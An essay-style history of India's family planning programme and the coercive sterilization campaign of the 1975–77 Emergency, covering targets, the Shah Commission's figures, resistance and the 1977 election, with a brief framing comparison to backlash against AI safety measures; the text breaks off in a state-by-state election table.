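# Forced sterilization, political backlash and the discrediting of family planning: India, China and the comparison with AI safety

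## Indian family planning before 1976, and how a backlash is measured

Between April 1976 and March 1977, India's family planning programme recorded 8.26 million sterilizations, three times as many as in the year before. Officials or police threatened or forced many people into the operation. This happened during the Emergency, from 25 June 1975 to 21 March 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties. Her Congress party then lost a national election for the first time, and sterilizations fell by almost nine tenths over the following year. According to *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*, people know the Emergency in Hindi as *nasbandi ka vakt*, the time of sterilization.

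The campaign's effect on family planning in general is harder to determine. A government can lose power over a hated policy while people keep using the policy's harmless parts, or people can come to distrust everything that resembles it. China, which limited births by law and often by force, is a second case. The same question applies to AI safety measures such as testing, audits and limits on training, because harsh enforcement of some might turn people against the rest. For India, the answer depends partly on the programme's record before the Emergency, because the programme had already gone through two booms and two slumps by 1975.

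### From clinics to targets

India put family planning into its First Five-Year Plan, which began in 1951 and reached parliament in December 1952, and so became the first country with an official programme to slow population growth. The budget was small, at 6.5 million rupees, or about 1.44 million dollars (Srinivasan 2014, *Family planning programs in India*). The health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, was a disciple of Gandhi and opposed artificial contraception, so she asked the World Health Organization for help with the rhythm method, in which couples avoid sex on fertile days. Its envoy devised a string of 28 coloured beads on which a woman could count her cycle, but some of the strings ended up on the horns of cows (Oscar Harkavy and Krishna Roy, in the World Bank's *The Global Family Planning Revolution*).

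Prime Minister Nehru's planners wanted clinics that offered condoms, diaphragms and foaming tablets, and by 1961 they had 4,165 clinics. They assumed that couples already wanted fewer children and would come. Few came, and Srinivasan puts the share of couples using contraception in 1961 at 0.2 per cent. Middle-class women volunteered to promote family planning in villages and slums, with mixed results. One volunteer, S. K. Khan, could not hold a meeting in the village of Mahomedpur in June 1960 because of a rumour that family planning workers gave injections that stopped births altogether. Some suspicion of the programme therefore predates the Emergency, so the events of 1976 cannot explain all later distrust.

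Official attitudes changed after the 1961 census showed a population 21 per cent larger than in 1951. Over the next few years, two border wars and failed monsoons left India dependent on American food, which the US government linked to population control. The Ford Foundation, which had consultants working with the health ministry, and the Population Council, founded by John D. Rockefeller III, also pressed for population control. But Indian elites had worried about the birth rates of poor, lower-caste and Muslim families since before independence.

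In 1962 the government set a goal of cutting the birth rate from about 41 per 1,000 people to 25 in roughly a decade. According to Srinivasan, India reached that rate in 2002. From 1963 family planning workers went from house to house. The central government set a yearly target for the number of "acceptors" of each contraceptive method, meaning people the programme recorded as taking it up. It divided these targets among states, districts and individual workers, with little regard to local conditions. For 1966–67 the national targets were 2.33 million insertions of the intrauterine device (IUD) and 1.38 million sterilizations.

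In 1966 the central government began paying the states for each procedure: 11 rupees for an IUD, 30 for a vasectomy and 40 for a tubectomy (Prakash, *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*). The states split the money among the patient, the medical staff and the "motivator" who had brought the patient in. Motivators needed no training, and many were rich, powerful locals whom poor neighbours could hardly refuse.

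A vasectomy, the simpler of the two operations, cuts the tubes that carry a man's sperm and takes about fifteen minutes under local anaesthetic. A tubectomy closes the tubes that carry a woman's eggs to the womb, and at the time it required a hospital stay. Planners liked both because the patient decided once and the programme did not have to rely on the couple afterwards. R. A. Gopalaswami, who ran the 1951 census and later headed the Madras civil service, calculated that seven vasectomies a year for every 1,000 people, kept up for ten years, would prevent all fourth and later births and bring the birth rate to 25 per 1,000. Srinivasan thinks this reasoning simplistic. For India's 1970 population of 540 million, Gopalaswami's rate meant about 3.8 million operations a year, more than the programme managed in any year before the Emergency.

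Ministers described family planning as a war. Asoka Mehta, the planning minister, accepted in advance that "some will get hurt, something will go wrong". Indira Gandhi's government later jailed him, and he became an outspoken critic of the Emergency.

### The loop and the camps

The IUD was the first method that the programme pushed on a mass scale. It is a small device, at that time a plastic loop, which a doctor places in the womb and which can prevent pregnancy for years. The Population Council gave India a million loops. They arrived unsterilized, with one inserter for every twenty, and the doctors in the camps and mobile vans had little training in inserting or removing them. *Achievements of Family Planning Programme*, from India's statistics ministry (MOSPI), records a peak of 910,000 insertions in 1966–67, about two fifths of the target. Women complained of pain and heavy bleeding,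 staff often ignored them, and word spread. Insertions fell to 669,000 the next year and 479,000 the year after, and according to the World Bank chapter, doctors for a time removed more loops than they inserted. Officials blamed unfounded rumours that the loop caused cancer, but the women's reports of bleeding were true.

The programme relied more on vasectomy after that, and in 1970 it began to perform the operation on a large scale. In December of that year S. Krishnakumar, the collector (chief administrator) of Ernakulam district in Kerala, opened a month-long sterilization camp with marches, banners, free transport, a raffle and a package of cash and food worth about a month's income for a typical patient. Surgeons did more than 15,000 vasectomies there, and over 63,000 at a second camp in July 1971. Other districts copied the model, and one camp was held inside Bombay's main railway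 station. A favourable account in The Hindu describes safe operations in a festive atmosphere and credits the Ernakulam campaign with winning Kerala over to family planning. The campaign may have helped, but Kerala's public was willing, and its response was no guide to how people in the northern states would react. About 60 per cent of people in Kerala could read in 1971, against some 18 to 20 per cent in Bihar and Rajasthan.

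Gandotra, in *Mass Vasectomy Camp*, analysed interviews with 613 men from rural Baroda district, Gujarat, and 222 from Baroda city, all sterilized at camps between November 1971 and January 1972. Among the rural men, 39 per cent had little or no prospect of further children, as did 26 per cent of the city men, for reasons such as having no wife, having a wife past menopause, or one of the couple having already been sterilized. Asked who had influenced them most, 26 per cent of the rural men named the collector's office, revenue officials or the police, and 21 per cent named family planning staff. Only 8 per cent said they might have come without a payment. Gandotra concluded that coercion "may not be ruled out" in some cases. The number of men sterilized is therefore a poor measure of births prevented or of consent.

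Sterilizations reached 3.12 million in 1972–73 and fell to 0.94 million in 1973–74. Prakash traces the fall to the 1973 oil crisis, which squeezed the family planning budget, and *Reproductive Politics* points to the withdrawal of payments when money ran short. The MOSPI series fits that explanation well, because only vasectomies fell.

| Thousands | IUD insertions | Vasectomies | Tubectomies | Condom users (estimate) |
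|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 910 | 785 | 102 | 465 |
| 1967–68 | 669 | 1,648 | 192 | 475 |
| 1968–69 | 479 | 1,383 | 282 | 961 |
| 1972–73 | 355 | 2,613 | 509 | 2,398 |
| 1973–74 | 372 | 403 | 539 | 3,010 |
| 1974–75 | 433 | 612 | 742 | 2,521 |

Vasectomies fell by 85 per cent in a single year, while tubectomies rose slightly and condom use rose by a quarter. The rise in condom use suggests that men had not turned against family planning itself. Most of those who had vasectomies before the fall seem to have done so for the payment.

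It is less clear whether the end of the IUD boom hurt the rest of the programme. Harkavy and Roy report a belief that it had soured people on the whole programme by the early 1970s. But vasectomies doubled in the year IUD insertions first fell. Hunger caused part of that rise. In Bihar, which had a famine in 1966–67, the number of people coming forward for an IUD or sterilization rose from 100,000 to 200,000 in a year, mostly for sterilization, which paid more. Vasectomies then fell to 879,000 by 1970–71, so some wider disenchantment is possible, but there is no sign in the table that women's refusal of the IUD discouraged couples from using condoms.

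Officials also reported these figures on their own performance, under a system that rewarded high numbers. Srinivasan lists falsification among the programme's two main problems, so a fall in the figures after a boom may partly reflect less falsification.

Historians disagree about how voluntary sterilization was before 1976. Marika Vicziany, whose work Prakash follows, argues that the Emergency did not invent coercion. The poor and lower castes made up most of those who took the payments, they came in greatest numbers during drought, and the person asking was often a landlord or a magistrate. Several states had already gone beyond payment. Kerala and Mysore barred maternity leave for government employees with three or more children, and Maharashtra proposed denying medical treatment to families of that size. The argument on the other side is that a man who turned down 70 rupees in 1971 generally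 went home, which many men could not do in 1976. The disagreement depends largely on whether someone with no other way to eat is free to refuse. On either view, there was some coercion before 1976, so a comparison with those years measures only the escalation.

### Backlash and discrediting

A coercive policy can lead to backlash, discrediting or both. A backlash is a hostile reaction to the policy itself, shown in protest, votes or refusal. Discrediting happens when voluntary or harmless measures lose acceptance because people associate them with the coercive one. The IUD produced a backlash, since women refused it, but there is little evidence of discrediting. Discrediting can also happen without much visible backlash, for instance where people dare not protest but quietly stop going to the clinic.

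Researchers can count four signs of these reactions. Votes are the most visible, and they measure backlash, but imprecisely, because Indian voters in 1977 were judging arrests and press censorship as well as sterilization.

Use of the coerced method, which in India was chiefly vasectomy, is easy to track, but a drop in use does not by itself show a backlash. Use falls once the pressure or the payments stop, even if nobody is angry, as it did in 1973–74. A better measure is how long use stays low after officials offer the operation again on decent terms.

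The use of methods that nobody was forced to take, such as condoms and the pill, is a closer measure of whether family planning was discredited. If their use declines along with vasectomy, people may have lost faith in family planning altogether. The decline could also be due to closed clinics, because a government frightened by the backlash may cut supply just as demand drops.

The broadest measure of backlash is trust in services unrelated to limiting family size, such as vaccination and hospital births, which family planning workers often also provide. *When sterilizations lower immunizations* (2023) applies this measure to the Emergency and tries to separate a loss of trust from a loss of supply.

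### Difference-in-differences

All four signs also change for reasons other than a backlash. Vaccination rises as roads and clinics spread, and condom use rises with schooling. To isolate a campaign's effect, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places the campaign hit hard with the change in places it hit less.

Suppose a sterilization drive in 1976 is intense in one district and minimal in another, and someone records the share of infants vaccinated in each district before and after the drive.

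| | 1975 | 1978 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-hit district | 40% | 37% | −3 points |
| Lightly hit district | 50% | 56% | +6 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison district from the change in the hard-hit district: −3 − (+6) = −9. On this estimate, vaccination in the hard-hit district would have reached 46 per cent without the drive, so the drive lowered it by 9 points. The district's own 3-point fall understates the damage, because vaccination was rising elsewhere and probably would have risen there too. The 19-point gap between the districts in 1978 overstates it, because 10 of those points existed before the drive.

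The estimate rests on an assumption known as parallel trends. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) writes it as

E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰),

where Y₀⁰ and Y₁⁰ are the outcomes before and after that a place would have had without the policy, and A marks whether it got the policy. In words, the average change without the policy would have been the same in both groups. The levels can differ, as 40 and 50 do here. If the hard-hit district had a failing health service and would have gained only 2 points anyway, the true damage is 5 points and the method overstates it.

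Difference-in-differences can also understate the harm. Suppose news of the drive also frightened parents in the lightly hit district and lowered its vaccination rate by 4 points. Without the drive, that rate would have risen by 10 points and the hard-hit district's rate would have reached 50 per cent, so the real loss in the hard-hit district is 13 points. The calculation still gives 9, because it measures only the extra harm in the worst-hit places and misses any harm that all districts shared. This is a serious limit in India, where stories of forced operations spread far beyond the districts where they took place.

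The standard example of difference-in-differences is Card and Krueger's (1994) minimum wage study, described in *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025). They compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from 4.25 to 5.05 dollars in April 1992, and used Pennsylvania's change to estimate what New Jersey's would have been without the increase. This method assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which *Life Sequence Transformer* cautions that researchers seldom validate.

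Every Indian state took part in the 1976 campaign, so studies have no untouched state for comparison and instead compare degrees of exposure. One simple measure is excess sterilization, the rise in a state's sterilizations from 1975–76 to 1976–77 divided by the 1975–76 number. For the whole country it comes to about 2.1. *Male sterilization and violence* uses a similar measure, the growth in each district's share of sterilized couples between the same two years. The paper stresses that the campaign's intensity across districts was not random, and puts particular effort into judging whether the trends were parallel. The usual check is whether outcomes in the places being compared moved together in the years before. In India those years include the Bihar famine, the Ernakulam camps and the crash of 1973–74, each of which affected some states far more than others.

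## The sterilization campaign of 1976–77 and resistance to it

The campaign hit some states much harder than others, partly because the central government let each state decide how much pressure to apply and never made sterilization compulsory itself. Many state governments raised their own targets to please Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's younger son, who held no government post.

### The policy of April 1976

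Indira Gandhi left family planning out of the twenty economic aims she announced soon after declaring the Emergency. In January 1976 she told a conference of physicians that India "must now act decisively" or see its population double in 28 years. In February her son Sanjay announced a programme that soon had five points: family planning, tree planting, literacy, and an end to dowry and to caste. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* quotes the historian Ramachandra Guha, who thought the points other than family planning were too dull to make anyone's name as a leader.

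On 16 April 1976 Karan Singh, the minister of health and family planning, announced a National Population Policy that aimed to cut the birth rate from 35 per 1,000 people to 25 by the end of the Sixth Five-Year Plan. In *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh*, he said that "public opinion is now ready to accept much more stringent measures". He ruled out a national law on compulsory sterilization "at least for the time being", but only because many parts of the country lacked the staff and clinics to carry it out. States that considered themselves ready could pass their own laws, and Singh advised them to set the limit at three children and apply it to all citizens, whatever their caste or religion.

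The policy also spread the work beyond the health service. Singh promised group rewards to doctors, teachers, village and district councils, co-operatives and trade unions. Some states already gave priority for housing and loans to people who had accepted family planning, and he left each state to decide how far to take this. He also said the government would change its own employees' conditions of service to ensure that they had small families.

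Maharashtra took up the offer of a compulsory law. In 1976 its legislature passed a bill that would have forced couples to accept sterilization after their third child, but the bill never took effect because it did not receive the required assent of India's president. At the height of the campaign, therefore, no law obliged private citizens to have the operation. Officials compelled people through circulars, service rules and their control over things people needed. Gulhati (1977), in *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank working paper, judged that the April policy had opened the door to compulsion, and that the government had to retreat from this position even before it lost the election of March 1977.

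### How the pressure travelled

Much of what historians know about how the campaign worked comes from the Shah Commission. The government that replaced Mrs Gandhi's set it up on 28 May 1977, under the retired chief justice J. C. Shah, to investigate the excesses of the Emergency. The commission's third report reproduces many of the orders that officials sent one another. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a conference paper, uses them to trace how pressure passed from Delhi to the villages.

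The health ministry raised the national target for sterilizations from 2.49 million in 1975–76 to 4.26 million in 1976–77. State governments then raised their own shares to a total of about 9 million. Uttar Pradesh raised its target from 400,000 to 1.5 million, Bihar from 300,000 to 600,000, and Punjab more than fivefold. The conference paper attributes these increases to fear of Sanjay and a wish to impress him. He could have a civil servant transferred to an unwelcome post, or arrested under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial.

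Each state's chief secretary, its most senior civil servant, divided the target among the districts, and each district magistrate divided his share among his subordinates. In Andhra Pradesh the medical officer at a primary health centre had to produce 375 cases in ten months, a health visitor 100 and a nurse-midwife 50. Health staff could not reach such totals alone. On 10 July 1976 Bihar's chief secretary told district magistrates to bring in schoolteachers, education officers, village-level workers, supply inspectors and municipal staff. Andhra Pradesh gave every teacher and lecturer a quota of 20 sterilizations a year. In many places the quotas were weekly.

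Sterilization quotas had little to do with medical expertise. Haryana expected 15 cases a month from everyone involved, whatever their job. Assam required health workers to find 25 cases a month and staff with no medical background to find about 83.

Government employees who recruited too few people for sterilization risked their pay, promotion or jobs. Uttar Pradesh required every government servant to "motivate" people for sterilization, and could stop the salary or annual increment of anyone who failed. Bihar withheld the salaries of primary school teachers who missed their quotas, and Assam ordered the dismissal of its underperforming family planning educators. In Rajasthan, a meeting of district heads and police chiefs decided in September 1976 that the campaign's results would count in district officers' confidential reports, on which promotion depended.

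Government employees also had to undergo sterilization themselves. On 28 August 1976 Haryana's chief secretary ordered eligible employees with three or more children to do so by 31 October, and other eligible employees by the end of the year. Anyone in the first group who had not complied by 30 November faced disciplinary action.

Teachers and other low-ranking officials passed the pressure on to people with less power. Some teachers threatened pupils with lower marks unless a parent had the operation. Ticket inspectors offered passengers without a ticket a choice between a vasectomy and a fine or jail. Contractors on building sites threatened labourers with the loss of a day's wages. In Bombay, according to a later account by Srinivasan, staff at two of the main railway stations steered young men getting off the trains into vasectomy booths unless they had a card showing they had already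 had the operation. Police in Karnataka used a law against begging to arrest beggars and send them to hospital for sterilization.

In various places officials demanded a sterilization certificate before they would issue a ration card, allot a house or release water for irrigation. In Delhi, families evicted from slums could use one to secure a plot in a new settlement on the city's edge. According to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, the anthropologist Emma Tarlo later collected residents' memories of the Emergency and was struck by how many never mentioned whether they had wanted more children. Their choice had been about housing or work, and had little to do with family size.

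### What the Shah Commission counted

In August 2025 a member of parliament asked the government whether its records separated forced from voluntary sterilizations, and also asked about compensation for victims. The Ministry of Home Affairs' reply, *Data on Sterilization* (2025), did not say whether the records separated the two. It repeated the Shah Commission's totals, which do not, and did not mention any compensation.

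The commission counted 8,132,209 operations in 1976–77, 91 per cent more than the ministry's target. The table gives the commission's figures for nine states and territories. The last column shows excess sterilization, where 1.0 means that operations doubled in a year.

| | Operations 1975–76 | Central target 1976–77 | Operations 1976–77 | Excess sterilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 7.9 |
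| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 5.5 |
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 5.2 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 165,163 | 400,000 | 741,713 | 3.5 |
| West Bengal | 206,421 | 392,500 | 880,000 | 3.3 |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 2.8 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 1.1 |
| Maharashtra | 611,000 | 562,000 | 833,000 | 0.4 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.3 |
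| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 2.1 |

The health ministry's total is higher, at 8.26 million. The gap is probably due partly to the commission's figure for Karnataka, which stops at the end of February 1977, a month before the programme's year ended. Several states also reported figures rounded to the nearest thousand, which may have been provisional.

Sanjay's influence explains some of the differences between states. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* argues that he had most power where his mother had installed handpicked chief ministers, and lists seven such places: Delhi, Haryana, Uttar Pradesh, Himachal Pradesh, Rajasthan, Bihar and Madhya Pradesh. Four of these had the highest excess sterilization of any sizeable state or territory. But Andhra Pradesh and West Bengal, which are not on the list, rank above Rajasthan, Bihar and Haryana,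 so other state leaders evidently had their own reasons to join in.

The central target mattered little in some places. The ministry lowered Haryana's target from 74,300 to 52,000, but the state still recorded 222,000 operations.

Maharashtra's low score is misleading, since this was the state that tried to make sterilization compulsory by law. It carried out 611,000 operations in 1975–76, nearly twice its target, and the Emergency covered nine months of that year. If the pressure there began early, a measure that treats 1975–76 as normal will understate it. Studies that rank states by excess sterilization have the same problem.

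The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization during the Emergency. That is about one death for every 4,600 operations in 1976–77, or one for every 6,100 if 1975–76 is included. Either rate is high for a campaign that consisted mostly of vasectomies. The true number may be higher, because the death of a man at home from an infection some weeks later might never have been recorded. However, a death "linked to" an operation was not necessarily caused by it.

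The commission also received 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people, whom the programme's rules excluded. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often this happened, because the commission invited written complaints and many of the people whom officials had pressed hardest could not read or write.

Pai Panandiker, Bishnoi and Sharma (1978), in *Family planning under the emergency*, examined the new policy's incentives and disincentives in Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Punjab. Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh are at the top of the table above, so findings from these four states may not hold for India as a whole.

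### Who was sterilized

Eight million operations equalled about 8 per cent of the number of couples in which the wife was aged 15 to 44, according to *When sterilizations lower immunizations*. Most were vasectomies, which were quicker and so helped officials fill their quotas. Men were also easier to catch because they spent more time in streets, stations and offices, whereas officials would usually have had to enter a woman's home to take her.

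Some women came forward for a tubectomy to spare husbands who were under threat, but the programme's records would show these women as ordinary acceptors.

The rules excluded unmarried people, people over 55 and people with fewer than two children. Officials in a hurry ignored these limits and sterilized some men who had no children.

Most of the victims were poor, and many were from the lowest castes. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* describes the typical target as poor, illiterate and low-caste. Journalists John Dayal and Ajoy Bose, quoted in Outlook India, named Dalits (castes historically treated as untouchable) and Muslims at the bottom of society as the real victims. Intelligence reports from the time also indicate that officials singled out Muslims and tribal communities. The commission's table does not record religion, caste or income, so nobody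 can calculate each group's share of the total.

Better-off men could often avoid sterilization. A legal aid group's paper, also cited in Outlook India, describes raids in which prosperous men went free although they met the criteria, while some others had to supply a poorer man as a substitute to be released. The substitute counted equally towards an official's quota.

The campaign reached some people who were not among the poorest, mainly government employees. Clerks and teachers were easy to threaten because they had steady salaries. They also had to carry out the campaign, so a teacher in Bihar could be a victim of it while pressing neighbours to be sterilized.

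### Flight, raids and firings

Most resistance consisted of hiding. In the towns men stayed away from markets, buses, parks and government offices. In many villages they spent the night in the fields in case officials came for them. Some people rioted or attacked family planning workers, but these outbreaks were local and did not become a movement. The government had jailed the opposition's leaders, and Amnesty International estimated that the authorities detained 140,000 people without trial over the whole Emergency.

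Senior police officers in Haryana prepared for refusal at a conference on 26 and 27 October 1976. They agreed that police could help to motivate villagers, and advised colleagues who had to intervene to "err rather on the side of having extra strength", because a large force was often enough to end resistance.

Ten days later, on 6 November, the police raided Uttawar, a Muslim village in the same state. According to the Shah Commission, the villagers had asked the local administration to wait until after the harvest, and in response officials had threatened to arrest them on false charges of anti-national activity. Police surrounded the village and took the men away, and doctors sterilized them at a clinic despite objecting that some were ineligible.

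The Indian Express published the villagers' account on 8 March 1977. Loudspeakers woke them with an order for every male over 15 to gather at the bus stop on the main road. Police then searched the houses for anyone hiding, and officials took only the men they judged eligible to clinics. By contrast, *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* takes the commission to mean that doctors sterilized all the arrested men.

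Police shot protesters in at least two places. The first was near Turkman Gate, in the old city of Delhi, where residents of a largely Muslim neighbourhood resisted the demolition of their homes. Most accounts date the shooting to 19 April 1976, though some give 18 April. A sterilization clinic had recently opened nearby, and residents' anger at the two campaigns merged, but the demolitions were the immediate cause of the protest. The protest there is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to sterilization than its fame suggests. The official death toll was low, and unofficial estimates range from about a dozen to several hundred.

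The second shooting followed a protest, mainly over sterilization, in Muzaffarnagar, in western Uttar Pradesh, on 18 October 1976. Estimates of the dead range from about two dozen to fifty or more. Censorship stopped Indian newspapers from investigating either shooting at the time, which is one reason the counts still differ so widely.

Other places saw little of this. *Interpreting the Emergency* (Jaffrelot and Anil, 2021) describes a village in Maharashtra's Satara district that the anthropologist Lee Schlesinger studied at the time. Policemen came from the state capital around September 1976, knocked on doors, searched the fields and took what they could in cash or goods, threatening to detain anyone who resisted. Yet only 13 men in a village of 400 families were sterilized. Villagers mostly regarded the Emergency as a concern of the cities, and many preferred a strong government because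 it got things done. Jaffrelot and Anil place the core of the regime in Delhi, Haryana and western Uttar Pradesh, and argue that its hold weakened with distance from there.

### What the government could find out

When Karan Singh claimed that the public was ready for stricter measures, the government had been censoring the press for ten months. He cited a "lively public debate" on compulsory sterilization, but newspapers could not freely print the case against it. The Turkman Gate shooting took place three days after his announcement.

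Parliament still met, but its debates had lost their force. Jaffrelot and Anil point out that many opposition members were in jail and the press could not report dissent. When Singh laid the policy before the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 26 April, S. M. Banerjee, the member for Kanpur, called for a statement on family planning in Delhi. The speaker told him to wait for the debate on the ministry's budget, according to the Lok Sabha's *Statement on the National Population Policy* (1976).

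The officials running the campaign had little reason to report its unpopularity. A district magistrate could lose a promotion over a shortfall in sterilizations but gained nothing by telling his superiors that men were sleeping in the fields to avoid the operation. The figures that reached Delhi showed the programme far ahead of its target.

The one remaining source of information was the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, which sent weekly reports on public opinion directly to Mrs Gandhi. The Shah Commission later relied on the reports about family planning to reconstruct how people had responded. The government therefore had some warning, but its leaders had no independent accounts to check the reports against and did not have to answer critics in public.

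Censorship does not seem to have left Mrs Gandhi in complete ignorance, since the retreat from compulsion before the election, which Gulhati describes, suggests that part of the government had understood the danger by early 1977. But when she called the election on 18 January 1977, she seems to have expected a divided opposition to be unable to campaign effectively, and her defeat came as a shock. The Express could report on Uttawar only during the election campaign, four months after the raid. If newspapers had been free to report it in November, ministers would have faced the anger while they could still change course.

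### The Emergency as the time of sterilization

Rebecca Williams (2014), in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, argues that popular memory has merged the Emergency with *nasbandi* (sterilization), reducing it to a story of arbitrary "excess" and forgetting the planners' motives. Working from the Shah Commission's archive, she finds that planners saw sterilization as a technical solution to poverty. For years they had treated slower population growth as a condition of economic development, and Mrs Gandhi's promise to end poverty gave the existing programme a new push.

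The word "excess" suited almost everyone in 1977 because it let them avoid asking whether it was right to set sterilization targets for the poor. The new government could blame the Gandhis, and the commission's task was to investigate "excesses, malpractices and misdeeds". Congress politicians could apologize for overzealous officials.

Williams's argument needs some qualification. Sterilization was the part of the Emergency that reached people who had never read a censored newspaper or met a jailed politician, so it is reasonable for them to remember it above everything else. That memory does not seem to have been universal, since in the village Schlesinger described, *anibani*, the local name for the Emergency, meant "commotion". But Williams's account of what has been forgotten is convincing. In April 1977 the new government firmly rejected compulsion but, as Gulhati noted that August,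 endorsed many other features of the policy Karan Singh had announced a year earlier.

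## The 1977 election and how much sterilization cost Congress

India voted between 16 and 20 March 1977. Congress won 154 of the 542 seats in the Lok Sabha, down from 352 in 1971, and Mrs Gandhi lost her own constituency. The Janata Party, a new alliance of four opposition parties, took office.

Sterilization very probably reduced the Congress vote, especially in northern India. It is much less clear that it caused the party's defeat, because the other abuses of the Emergency also fell hardest on the north and the opposition had finally united. Congress recovered nationally by 1980, when it won 353 seats, one more than in 1971.

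### Votes and seats, 1971 to 1980

The figures for 1977 and 1980 come from two Election Commission of India reports, *Statistical Report on General Elections, 1977 to the Sixth Lok Sabha* (1978) and *Statistical Report on General Elections, 1980 to the Seventh Lok Sabha* (1981). The 1971 vote share is less certain. The swing given in an encyclopedia entry, *1977 Indian general election*, implies 43.7 per cent, while the news site Scroll.in (2015) gives 43.9. The northern row covers Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan, Haryana, Himachal Pradesh and Delhi, and the southern row covers Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Kerala and Tamil Nadu.

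| Congress | 1971 | 1977 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | about 44% | 34.5% | 42.7% |
| Votes | about 64 million | 65.2 million | 84.5 million |
| Seats | 352 | 154 of 542 | 353 of 529 |
| Seats in the Hindi-speaking north (225) | | 2 | 149 |
| Seats in the south (129) | | 92 | 93 |

Each constituency elects the candidate with the most votes, so a party's share of seats can change far more than its share of the vote. Congress lost 9 percentage points and 198 seats in 1977, then regained 8 points and 199 seats in 1980.

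Congress's national vote share probably understates its fall in 1977, because the party did not contest the same seats in both elections. In the 376 constituencies where it stood both times, its share dropped from 52 to 38 per cent, according to the data journalism site IndiaSpend, although some boundaries had changed in between.

Congress's losses were overwhelmingly in the north. In the south, it won 92 of the 96 seats it contested. IndiaSpend uses a looser grouping that counts Maharashtra and Gujarat as Hindi states, and reports that Congress lost 168 seats in six Hindi states and had a net gain of one in six others. When Congress recovered in 1980, three quarters of the seats it regained were in the seven states and territories of the northern row.

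### What people blamed at the time

Lawrence Malkin's *The Issue that Inflamed India*, a report in Time magazine, opens by saying that "one issue, above everything else, cost Indira Gandhi the election", and that the issue was sterilization. The timing makes this plausible, because sterilizations peaked in September 1976, only six months before the vote. Doctors performed more than 1.7 million that month, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to figures that Pramod Kumar Sur's *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy* (2023) takes from D. R. Gwatkin's *Political will and family planning* (1979).

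The political scientist Myron Weiner, who was in India during the election, found in *The 1977 Parliamentary Elections in India* (1977) that the opposition talked most about compulsory sterilization and political arrests. Sterilization was a main target in the north, but Janata candidates presented the election as a choice about ending the Emergency and restoring democracy. Many of them had spent most of the previous eighteen months in jail. The arrest of Jayaprakash Narayan, an elderly follower of Gandhi who had never sought office, seemed disgraceful even to many villagers.

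Speakers also chose grievances to suit each audience. They reminded factory workers that the government had suspended their annual bonuses and banned strikes. They talked to salaried employees about a scheme that forced them to put much of each pay rise into government bonds, to slum dwellers about the demolitions in Delhi, and to Muslims about police shootings and the ban on the Jamaat-e-Islami, a leading Muslim organization. Janata won one of its largest majorities in the Delhi constituency where the government had resettled people from the slums.

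Congress leaders handled the sterilization issue badly. They denied the reports, called them exaggerated, or blamed overzealous local officials. The blame infuriated the officials, who had been working under quotas from above, and the president of a federation of government employees publicly rejected the charge. Congress had therefore alienated many of the people who carried out the campaign as well as those subjected to it.

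Weiner thought the anger over sterilization and several other policies stemmed from the arbitrary power of officials and well-connected local bullies. Villagers had seen that nobody could protect them once elected politicians lost their influence, and they preferred even corrupt politicians to that.

Some causes of the defeat had nothing to do with how the government had treated ordinary people. After years of failed attempts, the opposition parties united because they had six weeks to prepare, they feared that another defeat would make authoritarian rule permanent, and Narayan refused to campaign for them unless they joined forces. Then Jagjivan Ram, a senior minister and the most prominent Dalit politician in Congress, resigned and formed the Congress for Democracy, which fought alongside Janata. Mrs Gandhi feared more defections, so she renominated most of her sitting members of parliament.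 Sanjay's Youth Congress had expected 150 to 200 nominations and received about 20.

As a rough test of how much opposition unity mattered, suppose two parties had split Janata's vote evenly in each northern state. Each would have had 34 per cent in Uttar Pradesh against 25 for Congress, 32 against 23 in Bihar, and 35 against 18 in Haryana. Congress would still have lost most of those seats. In Madhya Pradesh, though, its 32 per cent would have beaten two rivals on 29 each. Unity therefore explains some of the lost seats, but not why people stopped voting for Congress. Weiner made the same point using individual constituencies in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, where Congress candidates who had won in 1971 with 40 per cent or more fell to 20 or even 15.

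Scroll.in attributed Congress's defeat mainly to sterilization and Ram's departure. It argued that the suspension of democracy might have made no difference by itself, since the south, which neither sterilization nor Ram's departure had affected, did not seem to mind the Emergency. This is partly right, but sterilization and the suspension of democracy are hard to separate. Officials could force men to be sterilized partly because the government had jailed the politicians and silenced the newspapers that would have opposed them. The claim about the south is also wrong.

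### The test by state

Weiner, writing in 1977 before the Shah Commission reported, believed that the excesses of the Emergency had not reached southern India. The commission's figures, in the Ministry of Home Affairs reply, show two million sterilizations in the four southern states in 1976–77, a quarter of the national total.

If sterilization decided the election, Congress should have done worst where the campaign was most intense. The table shows the election results beside two measures of intensity: excess sterilization and the number of operations in 1976–77 per 1,000 registered voters.

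| | Excess sterilization | Operations per 1,000 voters | Congress vote 1977 | Congress seats 1977 | Congress seats 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | 7.9 | 44 | 32% | 1 of 40 | 35 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 5.5 | 16 | 25% | 0 of 85 | 51 |
| Delhi | 5.2 | 54 | 30% | 0 of 7 | 6 |
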